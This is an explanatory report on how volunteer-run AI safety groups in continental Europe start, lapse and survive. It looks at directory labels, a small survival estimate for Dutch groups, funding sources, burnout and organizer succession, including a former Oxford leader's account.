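# Organizer turnover and continuity in volunteer-run AI safety groups in Europe

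## What are these groups, and what does it mean for one to fail?

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm, including catastrophe, from advanced AI systems. Companies, universities and governments employ people to work on it, and many of these people first learned about the subject in a local group. A local group is a student or city group that meets in person to study, discuss or work on AI safety. Organizers, who are usually volunteers, run the group's activities.

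Most of the groups are young. *AI Safety University Organizing*, a summary from about 2024 of the views of organizers at 13 university groups, put the number of university groups worldwide at around 70, up from almost none a few years earlier. Many of them grew out of older effective altruism (EA) groups, which promote using evidence to do good, and have since become more independent. By March 2026, *Communities*, the AISafety.com directory, listed groups across continental Europe, from Bergen to Barcelona.

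There is some evidence that the groups matter to the field. In a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, involvement in a university group was the most common career influence, according to the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a 2026 project that looks for students to found new groups. The survey covered people already in the field, so it cannot show what share of a typical group's members enter it.

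### A normal year

These groups mainly offer newcomers an introductory course. Participants read set texts and discuss them each week in a small group with a facilitator, who is often only slightly more experienced than they are. AI Safety Collab, a course programme that local groups can run with ready-made materials, planned its winter 2026 round as an orientation week and four weeks of discussion, in groups of five to ten. Its summer 2025 round was longer, with an eight-week course and an optional four-week project. *AI Safety University Organizing* tentatively favours about seven weeks. It recommends with much more confidence that participants do the reading during the session, because many do not do it at home. Dropping out is also common, and AI Safety Collab reports a completion rate of 54% for its recent cohorts.

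A group can use an existing course instead of writing its own. BlueDot Impact (2026), which runs AI safety courses online, lets local groups use and adapt its curricula without asking, as long as they market the course under their own name. The French Center for AI Safety, CeSIA, offers a free textbook, facilitation guides, and certificates for participants who attend at least 80% of the sessions. In AI Safety Collab, the central team also handles applications and scheduling, but the local organizer still has to find participants and, ideally, facilitators. AI Safety Collab said it lacked the funds to pay facilitators in the winter 2026 round.

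People who have finished a course can move on to a reading group. Zurich AI Safety's *Paper Reading Group* discusses recent research and recommends that newcomers first complete an introductory programme. Safe AI Lausanne's *AI Safety Reading Group*, which began meeting every other Wednesday in March 2026, is open to people at any level. Groups also hold talks, social evenings and hackathons, where teams build something in a weekend. The organizers of the 13 university groups agreed that groups should hold socials every week or two if they have the capacity. They also agreed that campus and national culture affect what works, so their advice may not apply to every European university.

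Three groups in continental Europe show how much the mix varies. Students at Saarland University in Saarbrücken run AI Safety Saarland. They opened with a talk by Jan Kirchner, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, where they also presented a research programme and a fellowship for the semester. In November 2025 the group hosted the local site of an international hackathon, the *AI Security Hackathon*. Its *Semester Kickoff* in April 2026 had 78 registrations and talks by three researchers in a university lecture hall.

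AI Safety Aachen is also student-led and calls itself an independent initiative. It runs courses, hackathons and discussions, and its members help one another plan careers in the field. Its events are free and open to anyone. Stockholm AI Safety is instead a city group for researchers, developers, policymakers and anyone who is curious. It meets every other Wednesday evening for discussions, lectures or debates, and occasionally holds a casual social. Members do not need to be students, and the group's schedule does not depend on the semester.

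### Student groups, city groups and national organisations

A student group takes its leaders from one university, which limits how long anyone can lead it. *Student groups should prioritize succession planning*, written from experience of Yale's EA group in the United States, estimates that a quarter of all potential members leave every year and that an organizer has four or perhaps five years to gain experience. Organizers have less time than that to lead. Drawing on interviews with EA organizers, Antonio Azevedo points out in *What university groups may be doing wrong in leadership succession* that students need a while to learn the subject well enough to lead, and by then they have little time left. The evidence for AI safety groups is a handful of cases. In Britain, *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group* was written by someone who led Oxford's group for one year. According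 to OAISI's *Current members*, one of the Oxford group's co-founders went on leave in the third year of a degree to work for a research organisation in the field.

Some student groups divide the work into formal posts. AI Safety Amsterdam, which is affiliated with the University of Amsterdam, has a director and two co-directors, one of them a master's student, and an adviser who used to help coordinate the group in Delft. Durham AI Safety, a British group, has a lead organiser, a treasurer and a secretary.

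A student group's legal position depends largely on whether the university recognises it as a club. According to *Types of groups*, a guide for EA organizers, recognition usually brings free rooms, some funding and a stall at the clubs fair for new students. In return, the organizers must register the club, keep receipts and follow university rules. Several successful groups have never registered. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes a Canadian group whose founders kept it unofficial to avoid the red tape, and then found it harder to book rooms.

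Anyone who lives nearby can lead a city group, including people with full-time jobs. Organizers' time in the role is not tied to graduation, but a new job or a move can still end their involvement at any time, and nobody seems to have measured how long they stay. Funding and meeting space vary widely. AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ CIC* describes a network of people in research, policy and field-building (work that brings people into AI safety) who rent desks in a coworking space and meet there for lunch. In February 2025 its organizers had no funding and did the work in a personal capacity, according to a message that Gergő passed on to other organizers in *AIS Berlin, events, opportunities and the flipped gameboard*. A city group can also begin with almost nothing. EA Bonn's *AI Safety Bonn Kick-Off* announced a reading group that would "supposedly" meet every two weeks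 in a seating area of a public building, and left the details to be settled at the first meeting.

The two types sometimes overlap, since some groups in smaller cities serve both students and residents. *Types of groups* notes that in cities with both types, students can join the city group after they graduate, or during the holidays when the university group is quiet.

A national organisation supports the local groups of one country, for example by advising organizers and running events that no single group could manage. It is more likely than a local group to have paid staff and a legal entity, but a new one may have neither, and it can depend on one person just as the groups it supports can. Safe AI Germany, or SAIGE, started in January 2026 with a director who paid for it out of pocket. In its funding appeal, SAIGE promised to move beyond "volatile student initiatives" and build a stable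 national organisation. It listed registration as an association (*eingetragener Verein*, the usual legal form for a German club) among the plans that depended on funding. It also named its reliance on its director as a risk, because the momentum could collapse if the director burned out.

### The three levels of the Zurich proposal

*Scaling AI Safety in Europe*, a proposal written from Zurich in 2025, fits these types into a plan with local, national and international levels. Its author argues that the European field is scattered outside London, and that people stay engaged with a subject for longer if they can meet others in person, close to home and in their own language, which only a local group can offer. The author expects volunteers, perhaps students or people from EA groups, to run most local groups. This makes the groups easy to start, but they often lack the contacts to help members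 who are ready to look for a job in the field.

That is the task of the national level, which the proposal treats as the key one. A national organisation would connect researchers, companies and government, and handle outreach in the national language. The author describes several ways to build one:

- A government can pay for it, as the United Kingdom did when it put £100 million into what is now the AI Security Institute. (This is a state research body, so it is a poor model for an association of volunteers.)
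- Volunteers can start small at the national level. AI Safety Bulgaria began in 2024 with courses for the whole country and only later built up meetings in Sofia.
- A local group can expand, as EA Geneva did when it grew into EA Switzerland.

CeSIA fits none of these exactly. It came out of EffiSciences, which students from the four French *écoles normales supérieures* founded as a national body.

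An international network would coordinate the national organisations, share resources, distribute money and start local groups in countries that have no national organisation. The author's model for starting local groups is the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to animal protein and gives each of its student groups $1,000 a year in basic funding. The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) already connects people across the continent, but the author has a much bigger network in mind and suspects that ENAIS is short of money.

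The proposal is one organizer's plan, and its cases are organisations that grew. It also relies heavily on local groups, which have the least stable staff, because a local group has to survive long enough for a national organisation to grow out of it. The author treats a local group as a test that takes few resources, where if nobody comes, the city was wrong, the idea was bad or the organizer made mistakes. But a group can also stop while people still want to attend, because its organizer no longer has time.

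### Who pays and who helps

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the main funder of university groups until July 2025, when it closed its programme and handed most AI safety groups over to Kairos, a nonprofit that trains and supports people entering the field. Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* set out the replacement, which combines funding with mentorship for organizers of university groups. Pathfinder was still taking applications for autumn 2026. For groups without a legal entity, Kairos works through a fiscal sponsor, an established organisation that holds money on their behalf. The organizer gets a card with a spending limit instead of a payment into a personal bank account.

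The Centre for Effective Altruism funds and advises EA groups, and much of the written advice on leadership changes comes from people close to it. ENAIS, which runs AI Safety Collab, was founded in 2023 with a board of what its founders called "temporary volunteers". Pathfinder is open only to university groups, so city groups such as those in Berlin and Stockholm have to find support elsewhere.

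### What counts as failure

Organizers often say that a group has "fizzled out". *Student groups should prioritize succession planning* uses the phrase for any group that has declined so much that it is no longer valuable to its members or appealing to newcomers. That includes groups that teach badly, groups whose events do not take place, and groups that have disbanded. It helps to distinguish these situations because they call for different remedies.

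A group may simply do less, for example by dropping its course but keeping its reading group, or by meeting monthly instead of weekly. *Communities* grades groups from "very active" to "inactive", and in March 2026 it listed Maastricht and Vienna as "semi-active". Low activity isn't necessarily a sign of trouble, since *Types of groups* gives one meeting a month as the average for its less active city groups.

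A summer pause is even less alarming, because most student groups stop when teaching stops. A group that is silent in August may be healthy, and the test is whether it starts again with the new term.

A lapse, by contrast, means that the group has stopped holding activities, whether or not anyone formally dissolved it. The directory lists AI Safety Uppsala, for example, as inactive because its original organizer no longer has the time. Lapses are easy to miss from outside. *Communities* also lists AI Safety Würzburg, a student group, as inactive, but the group's profile on the EA Forum, a discussion site, still invites students to get in touch and learn together. A group's own description is therefore weak evidence that it is still active, though it is good evidence of what its founders meant to do.

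Dissolution is a formal act, in which the members of a registered association vote to wind it up or a university strikes a club off its list. An informal reading group has nothing to dissolve, so it can only lapse. A recognised club can stop meeting while it stays registered, or lose its registration through missed paperwork while people still want to meet. *Types of groups* counts re-affiliating a dormant club among an organizer's ordinary administrative tasks.

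Revival is the restart of a lapsed group, by its old organizers or by new ones. In Hazem's *Help revive EA at UPenn*, a first-year student describes restarting an American EA group, at the University of Pennsylvania, that had been inactive since spring 2024. At the time of writing, the group had two organizers, two advisers and about ten interested members. It had held three socials and regained access to its website and logins. PSF's *Reviving a Dormant Community*, a guide from the foundation behind the Python programming language, recommends that organizers find out early why events stopped and whether they can still access the old domain names and email server.

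A group can also keep its name and its meetings while losing most of what its earlier organizers knew. Antonio distinguishes succession, finding and choosing the next leader, from handover, passing on the work. A group can manage the first and fail at the second. In Antonio's account, new leaders may lack access to the group's documents, spend its money poorly because they are inexperienced, or coordinate badly with lecturers and university offices. Some knowledge is hard to pass on because organizers learn it only by doing the work. Such a group has not lapsed, but its new leaders have to relearn what the old ones knew. A group can also stop meeting while its founder still lives in town and the contacts and passwords are intact, and restarting it may be easier than repairing a group that has lost its knowledge. A directory would list the group that stopped meeting as inactive and the other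 as active, so evidence about lost knowledge has to come from the organizers.

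## How many European groups have stopped or come back, and what is known about why?

Nobody appears to have published a survival rate for Europe's AI safety groups. The closest thing to a census is *Communities*, the AISafety.com directory. On 30 March 2026 it listed 33 groups in continental Europe and marked four as inactive, with a reason for only one. Organizers have also written accounts, mostly from groups that are still running, and a 2023 report on the Dutch groups makes it possible to follow a small set of them over time. These sources show that some groups last more than two years, but they are too limited to show whether the share of groups that lapse is low or fairly high.

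### The directory count

The count of 33 leaves out coworking spaces, umbrella bodies such as ENAIS and SAIGE, and groups in Britain, Ireland, Russia and Turkey. It includes seven national groups, such as AI Safety Bulgaria, because most of them run courses or meetings themselves. The table compares the March list with an undated copy of *Communities* that is probably slightly older.

| Label | Undated copy, early 2026 | 30 March 2026 |
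|---|---|---|
| Very active | 9 | 10 |
| Active | 19 | 17 |
| Semi-active | 2 | 2 |
| Inactive | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 33 | 33 |

In March, 27 of the 33 groups (82%) had one of the two highest labels, and four (12%) were inactive: Munich AI Alignment, AI Safety Würzburg, AI Safety Uppsala and Positive Impact Society Erasmus, a Rotterdam student group that worked partly on AI safety. All four were city or university groups, and without the seven national groups, the inactive share rises to 4 of 26 (15%). The four are in Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands, but so are 20 of the 33 groups, so the pattern may be due to chance.

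The undated copy labeled the groups in Maastricht and Vienna semi-active, along with Warwick AI, a British student society that was not on the March list.

Three of the eight British groups in the March list, excluding workspaces, were inactive: Safe AI London, the Oxford AI Safety Reading Group and the Cambridge Long View Initiative. But London, Oxford and Cambridge each had another group labelled "very active", so people there still had a group to join. None of the four continental cities with an inactive group had a second group on the list. Newcomers are therefore probably worse off when a group lapses in Würzburg or Uppsala than when one lapses in London, though unlisted meetings may fill some of the gap.

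The directory does not define its labels, and the top two do not seem to reflect how often a group meets. AI Safety Bergen, a student organisation with weekly meetups, is labelled "active", while AI Safety Berlin, which usually meets once a month, is labelled "very active". The distinction between active and inactive groups is probably more reliable, since it is easier to judge whether a group does anything.

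Even a perfectly accurate directory would show only the share of listed groups that are inactive on a given day. That share depends on how often groups stop and on how long the directory keeps them listed afterward. If its editors deleted every group after a year of silence, the directory would show few inactive groups even if many had stopped over the years.

### Why the list misses lapses

According to its *About us* page, AISafety.com maintains the directory on about $100,000 a year, with one full-time employee, one part-time employee and volunteers. Bryce Robertson, who works on the site, has published a maintenance schedule under which the team plans to check all the communities every three months and makes corrections in between when it learns of a change. The schedule lists asking organizers for an update every six months only as a "maybe". A label can therefore be three months out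 of date even if the team keeps to its schedule, and longer if a group has gone quiet but left its website up.

An American case suggests that directory labels may lag behind a group's actual activity. Hazem and galchen2 (2026) write in *Help (re)start AI Safety at UPenn!* that the AI safety group at the University of Pennsylvania was quite active until late 2024. In March 2026 the directory still listed a group at that university, SafeAI@Penn Labs, as semi-active. If this is the same group, it kept the label for more than a year after its active period ended.

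Some groups leave the list altogether between the two copies. The undated copy must come from 2026, because it includes SAIGE, which started that January. It is probably older than the March copy, because it lacks Frankfurt AI Safety, which SAIGE was still helping to set up in its first months. Both copies list 33 continental groups, but the March copy includes Frankfurt and omits Pôle Sécurité de l'IA, a student group at Sorbonne University that was labelled "active" in the undated copy. The March copy also omits the British groups at Warwick and Bristol, and it lists the Rotterdam group as inactive rather than active.

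A group missing from the list may have stopped, but it may also have merged with another group, changed its name or asked to be removed. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which grew out of Sciences Po in Paris, also dropped off the list, perhaps because it is a policy organisation rather than a local community. If the Sorbonne group did stop, someone who read only the March list would not learn that it had existed.

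Other groups never get on the list. In *Bryce Robertson's Shortform*, Robertson announced a map of more than 100 in-person groups around the world and asked readers to report any that were missing, so a group can stay off the map if nobody reports it. Neither copy includes Malmö Lund AI Safety, a community in southern Sweden, although it may be too new. Both also omit the reading group that the mAI alignment lab started at the University of Bonn in February 2025, and NAISI, a British group whose page, *Nottingham's Student-Run AI Safety Group*, lists a governance course for spring 2026.

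This problem was probably worse in earlier years. In *A living document of AI safety communities*, plex invited readers to extend and correct the directory's predecessor, a live document that volunteers maintained. Its new section for student groups had just 12 entries, according to an update in the comments on *AISafety.community*. In another comment there, a reader mentioned a private list of about 40 university groups, most of which had no public online presence. Many groups from that period may have left no public trace, which would make it impossible to check now whether they stopped. Even a full set of old copies would over-represent groups that were organised enough to have a website.

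These gaps distort the count in different directions. Including the Bonn group, for example, would add an active group and so lower the inactive share. But the number of lapses is probably higher than four, because deleted and unlisted groups can only add to it.

### Six Dutch groups over 2.4 years

A better way to measure survival is to take every group on a list from one date and look for each one later. This can be done on a small scale for the Netherlands. *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum* (HenningB and Herbert, 21 November 2023) reported on groups in six cities and gave participation figures for five.

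| City | Completed a course by November 2023 | Attended hackathons by November 2023 | Label in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 20 | 6 | Active |
| Delft | 48 | 55 | Active |
| Eindhoven | No figure | No figure | Active |
| Groningen | 40 | 7 | Very active |
| Tilburg | 19 | 6 | Active |
| Utrecht | 35 | 0 | Very active |

About 2.4 years later, all six groups were active or very active, but six is too few to rule out a high lapse rate.

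To see why, suppose that every group has the same chance *p* of lapsing in any given year, and that one group's lapse does not affect the others. The time between the report and the March list is 2.36 years, so the six groups together went through about 14.1 "group-years" (6 × 2.36). The probability that none of them lapses in that time is:

(1 − *p*)^14.1

The highest lapse rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is about 19% a year, found by solving (1 − *p*)^14.1 = 0.05. At that rate, a single group has a 61% chance of lasting 2.36 years, and the chance that all six last is 5%. The chance that all six last rises to 23% at a lapse rate of 10% a year, and to about half at 5% a year.

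The Dutch record is compatible with 5% of groups lapsing each year, which would leave about 77% still running after five years, and with 19% lapsing each year, which would leave about 35%.

The sample probably also overrepresents groups that lasted. HenningB and Herbert collected their information from groups that could send someone to a national meeting or answer a survey, and the five groups with figures had already taken people through a whole course. A group that failed in its first semester would have been missed. The directory lists three more Dutch groups. In March 2026, Nijmegen's was labelled active, Maastricht's semi-active and Rotterdam's inactive. The last two were the only Dutch groups with a label below active, and neither was in the 2023 sample.

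There is no record of whether those three groups were already running in November 2023. If they were, the Netherlands had one lapse among nine groups in about 21 group-years. That is about 5% a year, with an upper limit of 20%, which barely changes the conclusion.

The Dutch groups were also not independent of one another. In 2023 the Amsterdam, Delft, Eindhoven and Groningen groups took part in a virtual talk by OpenAI researchers that drew more than 1,500 people. The adviser to AI Safety Amsterdam came from the Delft group. Groups with such close ties may survive or fail together, so they provide less evidence than six unrelated groups would. The real upper limit is therefore probably above 19%.

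The directory shows only a group's current label, so it would also miss an interruption, such as a group stopping in 2024 and restarting in 2025. Such a gap would not be surprising, since in 2023 the groups named limited organisational capacity as a main challenge and attributed it to their reliance on volunteers.

The two copies of the directory allow a second, rougher estimate. In the older copy, 30 continental groups had a label above "inactive". At most about three months later, Rotterdam's label had changed to "inactive" and the Sorbonne's had disappeared. Thirty groups over three months is 7.5 group-years, so one lapse implies that about 12% of groups lapse each year, and two lapses imply about 23%. One or two events are a very weak basis for a rate. The figures may also be too high, because a single update of the directory can record several older lapses at once. If the undated copy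 is actually the newer one, the Rotterdam group restarted rather than stopped.

### The four groups that stopped

Of the four entries, only Uppsala's gives a cause, its original organizer's lack of time. The one-line note is the same in both copies and does not specify who supplied the explanation, what took up the organizer's time, whether anyone else helped run the group or whether the organizer looked for a successor. The organizer may still live in Uppsala, so the group may have stopped without anyone graduating or moving away.

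MAIA (Munich AI Alignment) described itself on the EA Forum as a hub for research, coworking and reading. Its profile still has links to a website and an email address, but lists no upcoming events. There is no record of when the group started, who organized it, how it was funded or why it stopped.

At least one person has since tried to bring people in Munich together around the same subject. *Munich, Bavaria "If Anyone Builds It" reading group* (hilll, 2025), posted in September 2025, announced a meeting in January 2026 to discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of human extinction from AI. The announcement does not mention MAIA, and there is no record of how many people came. The meeting therefore can't be called a revival of the earlier group, and it doesn't show why that group stopped.

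No cause is on record for Würzburg either. Its directory entry uses almost the same words as AI Safety Aachen's, describing a student-led initiative that aims to reduce the risks of advanced AI by "empowering students and academics". In March 2026 the Würzburg group was inactive and the Aachen group was very active, so their stated aims don't explain the difference. In its first months SAIGE was helping new groups in Frankfurt, Bonn and Nuremberg, and its announcement included no plan to restart the groups in Würzburg or Munich.

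The most recent lapse seems to be in Rotterdam. Positive Impact Society Erasmus, a student group at Erasmus University, taught students about AI safety and helped them find useful work in the field, mainly in AI governance. The directory doesn't explain the group's new label. Because AI safety was only part of the society's focus, it may have stopped entirely or dropped only this subject. The label could also be a late correction to an entry that had been wrong for some time.

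The four lapses have only one stated cause between them, which is not enough to say what usually ends a European group. This is partly because active groups have reasons to publish a review of their year, such as thanking a funder or attracting members, while explaining why a volunteer group stopped is one more unpaid task for somebody who has already run out of time. The most detailed accounts of what went wrong come from British and North American organizers, including a former leader of Oxford's group.

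### Groups that have lasted

Groningen has one of the longest records among the student groups. Populer's *AI Safety Initiative Groningen* gives 2022 as the founding year. It is a profile on an aggregator site and a weak source, but the date fits what the group has published. In AISIG's *Courses*, written for the 2024–25 academic year, the organizers said they had taught an introductory course to more than 40 students over two years, from bachelor's to doctoral level. HenningB and Herbert counted 40 people who had completed Groningen's course by November 2023. Either few people took it in the following year, or the group was using an old figure.

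The organizers then replaced that course with a newer one from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The new course also covers malicious use, accidents and society's dependence on AI. AISIG has also expanded well beyond teaching beginners. It runs research and discussion groups on topics from the inner workings of AI models to the effects of AI on jobs and democracy, and its website presents research by members. According to AISIG's *Research & Discussion Groups*, these groups meet every two weeks for about two hours, in cafés and offices around the city. They have no affiliation with the University of Groningen, although the directory calls AISIG a university group.

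A Dutch bachelor's degree normally takes three years, so the Groningen student group, which has lasted since 2022, has probably replaced at least some of its organizers. There is no record of who the organizers were, how they passed on the work or who paid for the group's activities. The group is therefore good evidence that a student group can last about four years, but it shows little about how.

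Hungary's group, Budapest AI Safety, is much better documented and has relied much less on volunteers. It grew out of the city's EA community. In autumn 2022 its founder, Gergő, led a trial course for about ten people while taking the same course for the first time. The group officially launched in February 2023, and 22 people applied for an intensive week of sessions before the semester.

The start was difficult. The team had planned a second half to the intensive course, but Gergő postponed it, partly because of internal troubles that the account does not describe. Most participants did not return for the regular weekly course when they had the chance. That course had 13 applicants of its own, of whom ten started and seven finished. At the end of February the team also ran a retreat for about 20 people, again without enough capacity to organise it properly. Gergő later thought that the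 group's overly ambitious goals had strained the team and probably reduced what it could achieve in the long term.

Many volunteer groups probably have these problems, but Gergő was soon able to hire people part-time to lead the technical and policy courses, which left more time for strategy and operations. By the end of 2023, four people were working a total of 70 hours a week for the group, according to EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary's *Growing together*. In early 2024 the group extended its courses to the whole country and became AI Safety Hungary. By autumn it had five staff working a total of about 86 hours a week.

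The report acknowledges funding and infrastructure from the Centre for Effective Altruism, help with salaries from another EA fund, and group support from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's grant page *AI Safety Hungary* records $22,450 for seminars, career guidance and support for local groups' programmes.

Some of AI Safety Hungary's work depended on one person even though the group had paid staff. In spring 2024 an intern looked after its social media. After the intern left, the group posted relatively little, and the staff acknowledged that they had failed to set up a sustainable system. The courses continued, but posting declined because nobody had arranged for someone else to do it, which is also why work stops in a group that loses its only organizer.

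In autumn 2023 the Hungarian team found two promising students at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics and hoped to help them start an EA group. The students ran an introductory course with eight participants and took part in a support programme for organizers, but the group then went dormant. The report does not give a reason. It was an EA group, so it does not count as an AI safety group here, but it shows that support from paid staff in the same city is not always enough to keep a group going.

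By February 2025 Gergő was writing on behalf of ENAIS, and in March 2026 the directory still listed AI Safety Hungary as very active. The group may have outlasted its founder's leadership, but it is unclear from the published accounts how much of the work Gergő had handed over by then.

Berlin's group has lasted with far less money. In early 2025 it still had no funding, and its organizers were looking for others to join them. Since then, 206 people have attended its discussion event *Getting European AI Right*. There is no record of whether the people behind the group's first event, the *AI Safety Berlin Kickoff Meetup*, were still involved. Volunteer groups in smaller cities such as Würzburg or Uppsala have far fewer people to draw on than Berlin's does.

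A workspace in Belgrade is a similar example, although workspaces are outside the count of 33. When AI Safety Hub Serbia opened, it had a three-month office rental and no legal entity, and was still looking for full funding. In March 2026 the directory listed an active, low-cost coworking space called Belgrade AI Safety. If this is the same project under a new name, it has lasted well beyond its first lease.

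The semi-active status of the Vienna AI Alignment Group (VAIA) is harder to interpret. VAIA is a network for professionals, so its members do not have to leave when a degree ends. Its contact address is at the city's medical university. Its public page links to a channel on a shared Slack workspace and lists no regular events. The group may have declined, or it may have been a loose network from the beginning. No one involved has publicly given a reason for its low activity.

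### Revivals

There is no record of an AI safety group in continental Europe being revived, but some revivals may have happened unrecorded. If new organizers restart a group under its old name, only its label in the directory changes. If they choose a new name, the group looks new, and a reader would need to know who ran the earlier group to recognize the revival.

The clearest documented case is from the United States. In August 2026, Hazem, the student who had helped restart the University of Pennsylvania's EA group, and a second student announced that they were restarting the university's AI safety group too. Hazem and galchen2 write that they had two mentors and were about to start the Pathfinder fellowship, but were still trying to regain access to the old group's email, Slack workspace, data and page on the university's list of clubs.

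Both students were about to enter their second year, so they probably arrived at the university in autumn 2025, after the old group's active period had ended in late 2024. They were probably never members, and they had to recover the group's accounts almost two years after it stopped being active. They could run the group for up to three years before they graduate. But the restart has only just begun, and the university's EA and AI safety groups now both depend partly on the same student.

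## Why do organizers leave, and why is there often no one to replace them?

The best evidence from continental Europe is about EA groups, not AI safety groups. Ilin, Oelfke and Jehn report on interviews from February to May 2020 with the coordinators of all the German EA groups they knew of. There were 25 active groups, most with five to ten active members. About six doubted they would last much longer, mostly because of the loss of their most active members, usually to jobs. At least one other group had broken up over an internal conflict.

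The coordinators were describing what they feared, not why a group had ended, and the pandemic was already disrupting their work. They may also have been too pessimistic, since EA Germany, the national association, counted 29 active groups in 2024, though it is unclear whether the six survived or new groups took their place. Nobody seems to have interviewed AI safety groups in the same way, so the evidence on them comes mostly from individual organizers' accounts and careers.

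### Jobs and fellowships

In spring 2023 the TU Delft newspaper, Delta, profiled Jan Wehner, a second-year master's student in computer science, in its series *Humans of TU Delft*. Wehner ran the Delft AI Safety Initiative with four other students. The group was about four months old and had already organised two hackathons and was teaching its introductory course for the second time. He told the newspaper that he wanted to do research to make AI safer.

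Jan Wehner has since made a career in AI safety. His staff profile at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, lists a PhD position at CISPA, a German research centre for computer security, and then a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The Delft group continued after he left, but there is no record of when he stopped leading it, or whether he left because his degree ended or because he had found a position. The two often happen at the same time, so it is hard to tell which one causes an organizer to leave.

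Some student organizers leave before they graduate. According to the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI), Oxford's current group, one of its co-founders took leave from a degree to work with the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. The co-founder remained an adviser to the group.

*The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups*, a guide for groups that expect very powerful AI soon, advises organizers who do impactful research not to trade it for more group work, on the grounds that the most impactful careers to come out of these groups have often been the organizers' own. By that standard, a departure can be a success for the field even if it leaves the group without a leader.

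The number of organizers who leave for jobs also depends on how many jobs there are. In 2023 the Dutch groups told HenningB and Herbert that there were too few AI safety jobs, both in the Netherlands and abroad. A shortage at home forces people who do find work to move away. But a shortage everywhere may keep some volunteers in the groups longer, so it isn't clear whether more jobs abroad would help the groups or draw away their organizers.

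### Degrees, exchange semesters and summer breaks

Graduation is the most predictable reason organizers leave. Suppose a student hears about a group at the start of a two-year master's degree, takes the introductory course in the first semester, leads a discussion group in the second, and takes over the whole group in the third. By the fourth semester, the student has a thesis to write. That leaves one good semester as leader, or two at most. A bachelor's student who starts equally early has perhaps a year more.

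Some groups begin with even less time to find new organizers. The founders of the Canadian group at the University of British Columbia knew they were about to graduate, and they write in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that finding successors "was still hard", although they eventually found some. Organizers who are all in the same year may also graduate together, so *Student groups should prioritize succession planning* recommends that such groups make an extra effort to find a younger organizer.

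PhD students can stay longer, and Amsterdam's group began with several of them. Stoop (2024) reports in *Initiative for safe Artificial Intelligence at UvA marks 1 year anniversary* that the group grew from a handful of researchers to 60 students and PhD students in its first year. Leonard Bereska, one of the founders, is not one of the three directors AI Safety Amsterdam now lists, but he supervises its research team of master's students, so the directors can still consult him. People interviewed for *Retention in EA* also raised stability, and one suggestion was to favour older organizers who won't move to another city.

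Exchange semesters are a plausible reason for organizers to leave, but there is no documented case of one ending a European AI safety group. Many European students spend a semester abroad late in their bachelor's degree, which is also when they would know enough to lead a group. If a group's only organizer went abroad, the group would need a stand-in for a few months, and the organizer might not want the job back afterwards.

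The evidence on summer breaks is only slightly better. *Student groups should prioritize succession planning* lists them among the risks to student groups. A break doesn't itself make an organizer leave, but one who loses interest in July has no meeting to miss until the autumn, so the others may not notice until they should already be advertising the new course. No published account attributes a lapse to this delay.

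### Exhaustion

The most detailed accounts of exhaustion are American. A former organizer of the EA group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison wrote *Things EA Group Organisers Need To Hear*. After one semester of newsletters and outreach, the author effectively became co-president of the group and president of a new animal advocacy group, while taking five courses. One experienced leader had graduated, others had stepped back for mental health reasons, and the new leaders still needed training. The author had to work out most of the new duties alone. Attendance fell, and the author became depressed and resigned from every post before the end of the spring semester.

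Each departure in Madison left more work for those who stayed, which made the next departure more likely. The two groups still finished the semester almost unharmed, because the author had already trained people who could take over.

*What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) describes students its author knows who treated running their university's AI safety group as a full-time job and did the bare minimum to stay enrolled. It also cites a survey of about 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes, in which 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The survey is weak evidence about student volunteers because its sample is small, self-selected and made up of people who work in these fields.

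Most organizers probably work far fewer hours than this. Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed 222 EA groups in 2020, 37% of them in continental Europe, and found that the median organizer spent ten hours a month on the group. Nearly half the organizers were 25 or younger. The difficulty they named most often in helping their members was a lack of time. Even ten hours a month can be too many for somebody with exams or a new job, which may be why Uppsala's organizer stopped.

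The evidence from continental Europe is thinner. The Budapest team strained itself with overly ambitious goals, and SAIGE named its director's burnout as a risk, but neither organisation closed. Funding does not remove the problem. AI Safety Support, which helped people enter the field, closed because of both burnout and a lack of money, according to a comment reply on *Shutting down AI Safety Support*.

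### A reluctant leader at Oxford

A former leader of Oxford's student group has described how it nearly ended up with no one to run it, despite having plenty of able members. The group was a team within an older student AI society. It ran reading groups, weekly talks followed by socials with free food, and research "labs" in which students spent about five hours a week for eight weeks on a small project. The talks were meant to bring people in, and the most interested would then join the reading groups and labs.

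The organizers had wanted to attract technical students interested in research, and they succeeded. But few of these students wanted to organize anything, since research seemed more exciting and had higher status, and most of them were bad at organizing. The author claims no talent for organizing or managing people, but was still one of the best candidates. The author was already busy and stressed, and took the job without enthusiasm because no one else seemed willing.

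The new leader mostly kept the previous year's plan because that was easier than designing a new one. The group tried to appeal to philosophers, economists, social scientists, engineers and computer scientists at once, and the author thinks it served none of them especially well. The talks took a lot of work, although most of the keenest members would have been happy with just socials.

Other students took on projects that excited them, and the author credits them with the group's biggest successes. Nobody was enthusiastic about putting up posters, preparing rooms, keeping attendance lists or writing to the university. The author didn't like assigning these tasks to fellow students, who had never agreed to have a boss, and as leader ended up doing many of them. After a month or so, the author had lost most of the excitement and kept going out of duty. Admitting this to the other organizers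 was hard because it felt like a personal failure.

The group continued, and the handover to the next leader went very well, which the author puts down to luck. The author would have offered fewer activities, let members run parts of the group on their own, and looked from the first day for people who enjoy organizing. This is one person's view of one year, and the author warns that the other organizers might disagree completely. The group would have looked healthy to an outsider all year, with speakers, members and a full programme, even though its leader had never really wanted the job.

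### Why training researchers can leave a group short of organizers

The Oxford account shows a selection effect. A group that wants to produce researchers attracts people who like research, and its courses and projects make them better at it. The members who learn the most are the best qualified to teach newcomers, but also the most likely to win a fellowship or get a job. A group therefore keeps fewer organizers as it gets better at producing researchers, unless it also recruits people who want to organize.

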